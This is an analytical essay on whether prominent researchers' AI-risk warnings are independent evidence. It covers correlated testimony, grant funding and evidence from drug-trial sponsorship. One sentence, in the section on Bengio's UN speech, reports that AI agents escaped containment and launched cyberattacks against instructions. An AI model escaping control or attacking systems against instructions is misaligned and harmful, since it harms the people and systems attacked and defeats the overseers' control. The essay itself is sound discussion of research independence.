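A researcher's warning can still have value as evidence if other people persuaded the researcher of the risk. In a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when such persuasion does make an expert's view worthless as evidence. He considered a layperson who has to choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can listen to their arguments, see who else agrees, and check their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past performance. A grant matters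 mainly as evidence of an interest, while independence matters when the layperson counts who else agrees.

Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, hearing that a follower shares it gives you nothing further, and neither does hearing it from a thousand followers, because all of them would have agreed even if the guru were wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if

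P(second agrees | first agrees and the claim is true) > P(second agrees | first agrees and the claim is false).

A second warning can therefore add evidence without being fully independent of the first. Suppose the first expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. A second scientist hears the argument from the first and checks it, with a 0.6 chance of agreeing if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the two warnings together have a ratio of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Two fully independent warnings, each with a ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 4. If the second scientist simply deferred to the first, the combined ratio would remain 2.

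Whether Russell and Bengio were persuaded by others or reached their view alone therefore matters less than it first appears. Both knew the argument for years before they accepted it, so neither behaved like a follower. The more important question is whether what finally convinced them would have been absent if the danger were not real.

Both men say the speed of progress in AI changed their minds. That speed is good evidence that very capable machines may arrive soon, and few people could judge it better than they could. But ChatGPT would have been just as fluent even if advanced AI were going to turn out easy to control. Bengio's change of mind in 2023 therefore adds a good deal of support to the claim that powerful AI is near, but less to the claim that people will lose control of it. The second claim still rests largely on the older arguments that Wiener, Omohundro and Bostrom made without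 having seen such machines.

#### Scientists who were not alarmed

The number of researchers who have voiced alarm also needs to be compared with the number who have not. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, observed that a collection of quotations can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, but that its meaning is unclear without knowing roughly how many big names there are.

To put her point in figures, suppose each senior researcher has a 20% chance of raising the alarm if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. Three who do so independently multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each colleague who considers the question and does not raise the alarm multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, so six such colleagues reduce the combined factor from 8 to about 4. The calculation should therefore include LeCun, who did not raise the alarm,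 as well as Bengio and Hinton, who did.

A list compiled by looking only for worried researchers is even harder to use as evidence. With these probabilities, about a hundred out of a thousand senior researchers would be alarmed even if there were no danger, which is more than enough to fill a list of twelve.

### How many witnesses the list contains

Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent witnesses that a group of overlapping ones is worth:

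effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of witnesses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If ρ is 0, you can't predict one witness's mistakes from another's, and if it is 1, they all make the same mistakes. Agreement alone doesn't raise ρ, since good witnesses agree when they are right.

If each witness gives an estimate with error variance σ², the average of n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number.

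With five witnesses and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of witnesses is 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Adding more witnesses of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 5 witnesses are worth | 12 witnesses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
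| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alexander's list has twelve names. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five names to twelve adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent witness.

The effect on a listener's odds can be large. Five independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 2 each multiply to 32, which would turn starting odds of 1 to 10 into 32 to 10. If the five are worth only 1.7 witnesses, the combined ratio is about 3.2 and the odds end up at 3.2 to 10. (This step assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.)

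The formula also assumes that all the witnesses are equally reliable, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that nothing pushes the whole group in one direction. AI researchers meet none of these assumptions. Hinton and Bengio are close friends who became alarmed in the same few months, so their errors are probably highly correlated. Wiener's errors are much less correlated with theirs, since he died before the technology existed. Nobody has measured ρ for warnings about AI, so 0.5 is an illustration.

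Shared donors are only one possible reason for researchers' views to be correlated. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths. People who learn from the same few writers are likely to share those writers' mistakes, whoever pays them. Senior scientists who made their careers elsewhere should reduce the correlation a little, which is a reason to value them even when they adopted someone else's argument.

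An unfunded group would not necessarily be diverse either. If ten scientists who had never met a donor all watched the same chatbot and overestimated it in the same way, ρ would be high even though no grant had caused it.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its origin. Adelstein accused Sacks and Weiss-Blatt of something close to it. He told Roytburg that some wealthy people thinking the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

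He is right about arguments. Anyone can examine Wiener's reasoning about the war-game machine. If a billionaire had paid Wiener to write it, the premises would be just as plausible and the conclusion would follow just as well.

Testimony is different from an argument because a listener who can't examine the reasoning is relying on the person. Suppose the listener began with odds of 1 to 10 that the danger is real and moved to 2 to 10 on hearing a scientist's warning. If it turns out that the scientist gave the warning only for the money, the listener should go back to 1 to 10 but no lower, because a worthless warning isn't evidence against the danger.

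Turing, Wiener, Good and Russell warned of catastrophe without being paid to do so. Funding would suggest that the case was weak only if donors had searched for years and found nobody who would give such a warning unpaid.

Gebru and Torres's history of artificial general intelligence needs the same care. Even if the goal of building it grew out of eugenics, that doesn't show that the goal is bad or that the machines would be safe. Present-day evidence can support or refute their stronger claim, that discriminatory attitudes survive among the people now building AI.

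## Whether later funding changes what a researcher says

Russell warned of catastrophe in 2013, before any safety philanthropy paid him. That doesn't show whether he would have felt free to withdraw the warning in 2022, when one donor had supplied about 95% of the known safety-philanthropy money that went directly to his centre. It is harder to check whether researchers have stayed independent than whether they formed their views independently, because if funding did constrain them, the evidence would mostly be statements they never made.

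A professor who wants a grant renewed has a reason not to annoy the funder, and sometimes knows what would do so. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would probably stop funding Bengio if he spent half the money on research it found unpromising. Directors also face pressure because they may put their employees out of work if they stop believing in the danger of AI.

Funding can also change what the public hears without changing what a scientist believes. Good Ventures' gift to Hinton helps him appear at more events, so his opinion reaches more people than that of an equally eminent colleague who isn't worried. A funder's priorities can affect what a scientist finds out, too. Someone with a grant to look for dangerous behaviour in AI models will probably find more of it than someone with a grant to make the models faster, and may become more worried for what seem to be good reasons.

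Funding can change what a scientist says without the scientist lying or even noticing. Bengio has described this process in himself, although he was referring to his career and not a grant. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers at AI companies, he writes that he used to believe what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. If a love of deep learning could shape his beliefs for years, an attachment to LawZero could also shape them, in the opposite direction.

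### Sponsored drug trials

Nobody seems to have measured how safety grants affect what scientists say about AI. The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where companies fund many trials of their own products and researchers can compare these with trials funded by others.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the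 evidence as moderate for the difference in findings and low for the difference in conclusions.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. This may be the finding most relevant to AI, because a professor can say things in interviews that his papers don't support, even when the papers are sound.

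Company-sponsored trials might report better results without being biased, because companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think effective. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three others. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies tested better drugs and chose weaker drugs to compare them with.

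Most of the 49% came from selective publication. The companies ran much the same trials as everyone else, but their disappointing results were less likely to be published. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

Ilse Brandt, the hypothetical engineer, decided on her own not to publish a reassuring article, much as drug companies withheld disappointing trials. Oostrom could count the missing trials because earlier reviewers had found them in registries and regulators' files. No register lists the articles that professors decide not to publish, so those can't be counted in the same way.

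### How a funder can shift a field without corrupting anyone

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors widely prescribed in the 1980s to prevent heart attacks. A large trial then showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate they killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

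Cardiologists had disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeat. A group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Manufacturers funded researchers who used the faster method, and those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their method became the standard even among researchers without industry money. Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies. When Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

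Holman and Bruner then built a computer model with no corruption in it:

1. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one with a true success rate of 50% and the other with 45%. Each uses the treatment that he or she thinks is better, and learns from the results and from colleagues' results.
2. Researchers count successes in slightly different ways, so a few of them have methods that flatter the worse treatment.
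3. A funder looks for methods that flatter it by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points, and pays those researchers to run extra trials.
4. The extra trials give their results more weight with colleagues.
5. Now and then a researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs more trials.

The last step has the most lasting effect. Suppose four of the twenty use the flattering method and everyone runs 75 trials a round. The four run 300 of the 1,500 trials, so a newcomer has a 20% chance of learning their method. If the funder pays each of them for another 100 trials, they run 700 of 1,900, and the chance rises to 37%. Each newcomer who learns the method may then attract funding too.

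In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger sums had a stronger effect. Holman and Bruner programmed the simulated researchers to ignore who paid them, so bribery and unconscious loyalty can't explain the result. The funder could not influence the outcome if all the researchers started with the same method, because it then had nobody to single out.

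AI safety fits the model's conditions. Researchers disagree about how to study the danger, universities reward productivity, and funders can choose whom to support. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he was already worried, and his centre trains students who will probably learn to see the problem as he does. Everyone involved may be sincere. But the model assumes that the funded view is wrong, and if the view is right, the same process helps the truth to spread. The number of worried researchers may therefore be growing because there is more funding rather than more evidence, and those researchers may still be correct.

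#### Choosing what the audience hears

A funder can also try to influence scientists' audience instead of the scientists themselves. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled this strategy. Their simulated scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one. Policymakers, who start out sceptical, hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the old treatment.

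Chance supplies plenty of such results. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, and the policymaker is trying to decide whether its success rate is 55% or 45%. A study with s successes among n patients should multiply the odds of the higher rate by

(0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(2s − n).

With ten patients per study, about 26% of studies will have fewer than five successes, so twenty scientists will produce about five misleading studies a round. These average 3.5 successes, and together they multiply the odds of the true view by about 0.05. Suppose a policymaker sees these studies and also hears directly from ten of the scientists, whose evidence typically multiplies the odds by 7.4. The net factor is 7.4 × 0.05, or about 0.4, so the policymaker moves towards the false view even though every study was done honestly. Hearing from all twenty scientists would raise the net factor to about 2.7, moving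 the policymaker towards the true view. Larger studies would also help, since only about 13% would mislead with 100 patients each, and fewer than one in a thousand with 1,000.

Paying to publicise worried scientists, as Open Philanthropy did for Russell's book, biases the sample of views the audience hears in much the same way, whether or not the scientists are right. A journalist who quotes one worried scientist and one unworried one does little to fix this. In the model, this kind of balance never left policymakers with more accurate beliefs than two randomly chosen results did, and it often left them with less accurate ones. A survey of many researchers would be a better guide than any two.

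### Where AI safety differs from medicine

A good reason not to apply the Cochrane percentages to AI is that Coefficient Giving has nothing to sell, whereas a drug company earns more when doctors believe that its drug works. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe should in principle be glad to learn that there is no danger, and Coefficient Giving could spend the money on other causes.

A mission can bias people too. A grantmaker might take her job because she fears extinction, hire colleagues who share that fear and fund work on it for ten years. She would then find it painful to conclude that the money was wasted, and few people around her would suggest it. It is hard to say whether that motive is weaker than profit, and the bias it creates is harder to correct with evidence. A trial that counted deaths exposed the problem with the heart drugs, but no experiment in the next few years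 could show in the same way that experts had overestimated the chance of extinction.

According to the University of Toronto, Hinton says that 99% of corporate investment goes towards making AI models smarter and 1% towards safety. If he is even roughly right, funders' choices about whom to support have probably helped researchers who aren't worried about catastrophic risk more than those who are.

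#### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Some safety donors have a financial interest in a product. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from the day Anthropic listed its shares. The report says Moskovitz was one of the company's earliest investors, has a stake likely to be worth billions, and used to be a non-voting observer on its board. He told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. On social media, he has worried that Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too quickly for society to control.

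Other donors have had stakes in AI companies too. Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, led the $124 million funding round that Anthropic announced in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part. It is unclear how much either still holds. Musk, who paid for most of the 2015 grants, now has his own AI company. Buterin's money came from cryptocurrency. The next large donors may be Anthropic's co-founders.

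It isn't obvious what would benefit a donor who holds these shares. Strict licensing would raise Anthropic's costs, but it might hurt smaller rivals more. Talk of immensely powerful AI may attract investors, but it may also frighten the public into demanding a halt. The conflict of interest is clearest when a researcher funded by Moskovitz wants to criticise Anthropic, because Moskovitz has a stake in the company. Even if he means to give the shares away, a fall in their price would leave less money for future grants.

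### Statements before and after the main grants

If safety money makes scientists exaggerate, their statements should become more alarming after they receive it. The table compares each researcher's statements before and after one date: August 2016 for Russell, when Open Philanthropy funded his centre; June 2025 for Bengio, when LawZero launched; and January 2026 for Hinton, when the university announced his gift. Bengio's date is imprecise because donors were already funding LawZero while it was a project inside Mila.

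| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Russell:** likelihood | More than an infinitesimal chance of disaster justifies action (2014) | No figure in the statements compared |
| Timeline | The case for putting off the subject has weakened (2014) | No date in the statements compared |
| Demands | AI researchers should change their field's goal (2014); a ban on autonomous weapons (2015) | The same ban, and extinction risk as a global priority (2023) |
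| **Bengio:** likelihood | No figure, but "desperate" and without a solution (early 2023) | No figure, but much more optimistic about a solution (January 2026) |
| Timeline | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years (August 2023) | Dangers are "real and imminent" (September 2026) |
| Demands | A six-month pause (2023); regulation (2025) | Licensing, liability insurance and incident reports; safety-minded staff should leave frontier companies (autumn 2026) |
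| **Hinton:** likelihood | Extinction "not inconceivable" (March 2023); 10% to 20% within 30 years (December 2024) | No figure; the future is "extremely uncertain" (January 2026) |
| Timeline | General-purpose AI in 20 years or less (March 2023) | AI smarter than people, probably in the next few decades (January 2026) |
| Demands | Extinction risk as a global priority (May 2023) | Public pressure on politicians (January 2026); an international regulator (October 2026) |

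Only Hinton gave a probability, on BBC radio in December 2024, before the gift, so none of the table's three rows on likelihood has figures from both before and after funding.

Russell made his main argument, that a capable machine with an incomplete goal is dangerous, before he received the large grants. He was also already asking governments to act, having called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015. ChatGPT's release explains his signature on the 2023 extinction statement at least as well as funding does, since Hinton, who had no known safety grant, signed it too. Russell's last known large grant ended around January 2026. If nothing has replaced it, his statements from now on will be better evidence of his independence than his earlier ones.

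If anything, Hinton's timeline became slightly longer after the gift. In the university's announcement, he also gave crime and job losses as much prominence as an AI takeover, though his donor is less concerned about them. He did call philanthropy "very important for AI safety right now", which is unsurprising in an article thanking a philanthropist. In October 2026, he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in demanding an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In their letter, they also asked companies to make AI security breaches public. Several such breaches had occurred before the letter, and these alone may explain the request.

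Bengio left the longest record of public statements. By May 2023 he was calling the competition between AI companies unhealthy (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 he complained that technology companies were lobbying against any regulation (Research Money, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). Early in 2025 he wanted companies to invest as much in safety research as in performance (TechRadar, *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*). That April, six weeks before LawZero's launch, he presented its main idea in a talk and again called for regulation (Bengio, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, 2025).

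Bengio's demands had become stricter and more detailed by 23 September 2026, the date on *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. But he had already been moving in this direction before LawZero existed, and he reused his comparison with a car speeding through fog. He also had new evidence, since AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks against instructions in the months before the speech.

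#### Bengio's optimism in January 2026

Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and he credited his work at LawZero. But he was no happier about existing systems, and that month he told Pomeroy and Whiting, in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, that companies and countries were racing ahead without attending to potentially catastrophic failures.

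A donor who wanted only stronger warnings would dislike Bengio's optimism. Bengio acknowledges that few of the people and organisations focused on catastrophic risk share it, so he was willing to disagree with the circles his donors come from.

Bengio's optimism suits LawZero very well, though. Its donors had paid for a method, and Bengio, its founder, called the method promising on the day it announced its new board. An institute that needs more money has to describe a serious danger and a solution within reach, and he described both. His optimism counts against the idea that donors pay for gloom, but it is weak evidence on whether he is independent of them. An announcement from him that Scientist AI had failed at something important would be better evidence of independence.

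#### The call to leave frontier companies

Bengio's open letter of 8 October 2026 fits donors' interests less well. He asked people who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He rejected the argument that each company must win the race because the others can't be trusted, and he named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the leaders who had not done enough. Anthropic was six weeks from listing its shares. A researcher mainly trying to protect his future grants would have had good reason not to criticize the company, since Moskovitz had invested in it and its founders may soon become major donors.

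Moskovitz might have agreed with much of the letter, given his own worries about the pace of AI, even if the letter was bad for his shares. Bengio was also partly using it to recruit. He wrote that LawZero lacked time and "people like you", and that it had a plan to secure billions more in funding.

The letter's date matters more, because three weeks earlier Canada and Germany had promised LawZero several times as much money as its known philanthropic donors had given. By October, Bengio could therefore risk annoying those donors. Nobody knows whether he would have written the same letter in the summer of 2025, when he depended on them.

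#### Why three cases can't settle the question

AI changed so much over these years that the statements of an honest, unfunded scientist would have changed too. A fair test would compare funded researchers with similar unfunded ones:

effect of funding = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before).

Suppose funded researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average before their grants and 25% afterwards, while unfunded ones moved from 10% to 20% over the same years. Subtracting the unfunded group's increase from the funded group's gives an estimated grant effect of (25 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 5 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the funded group alone would attribute all 15 points to the grants.

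Comparing how funded and unfunded researchers' statements change over time assumes that both groups' statements would have changed in the same way without the grants. That is doubtful, because funders look for people who are becoming worried. Unsuccessful applicants would be a better comparison group, but funders would have to publish their names.

Russell, Bengio and Hinton are also unusual because they are famous enough to find other support if a donor dropped them. A young researcher with one grant and no permanent job has much more to lose, so even if all three always stayed independent of their donors, that would be little evidence that she would.

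### What researchers and funders can do

A researcher can reduce the power of any one donor by having several. LawZero, which now has government money as well as philanthropic donors, is the clearest example. Evidence from medicine modestly supports the idea. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding (279 of 303) and in 80% of those with mixed funding (85 of 106). The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, and 80% is still high. Having more funders also means more applications and reports, and each new funder has its own aims, such as Canada's interest in sovereign AI.

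More funders may not help the field as a whole. Holman and Bruner added an independent science agency to their model and had it support the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because industry money had helped some of those researchers become productive, and the agency then rewarded them again. Something similar may have happened when two governments backed an institute that philanthropists had built up. In the model, the agency did better when it ignored the trials that industry had paid for. A real agency that ignored good research because of who funded it would anger applicants and might reject the best of them.

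Researchers with long grants and few conditions have to please funders less often. Russell has had two five-year grants from Open Philanthropy and a ten-year one from the Leverhulme Trust. The Future of Life Institute paid its longer 2015 grants one year at a time. The funder takes most of the risk in a long grant, because it must keep paying even if the work disappoints or the field changes. A ten-year commitment is also less attractive to a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years.

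Publishing the terms of a grant lets outsiders judge how much pressure the grant puts on the researcher. Open Philanthropy did this for Bengio's 2017 grant, but it also disclosed its advisers' doubts about parts of his research. Few professors would welcome that, and funders who expect recipients to object may publish less candid accounts.

When researchers advise governments, they can also say who pays them. Bengio told the Security Council that he was working towards AI that stays under human control, but he did not mention LawZero or the C$300 million it had announced a week earlier. He did better in his October letter, where he named LawZero and both governments and said that he was looking for staff, so readers could see how he might gain if they took his advice. Disclosure takes only a sentence or two of a speech, but it can make the speaker less credible. Oostrom cites evidence that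 doctors discount trials funded by drug companies, and listeners who treat scientists the same way will also discount those whom the money never influenced.

Disclosure would not have revealed Brandt's unpublished article. Drug trials suggest that committing in advance works better. Before accepting a grant, a researcher could publish a list of results that would make her less worried and a date for reporting on them. Those results could show publicly that she was wrong, and the funder would have paid for evidence against its own cause.
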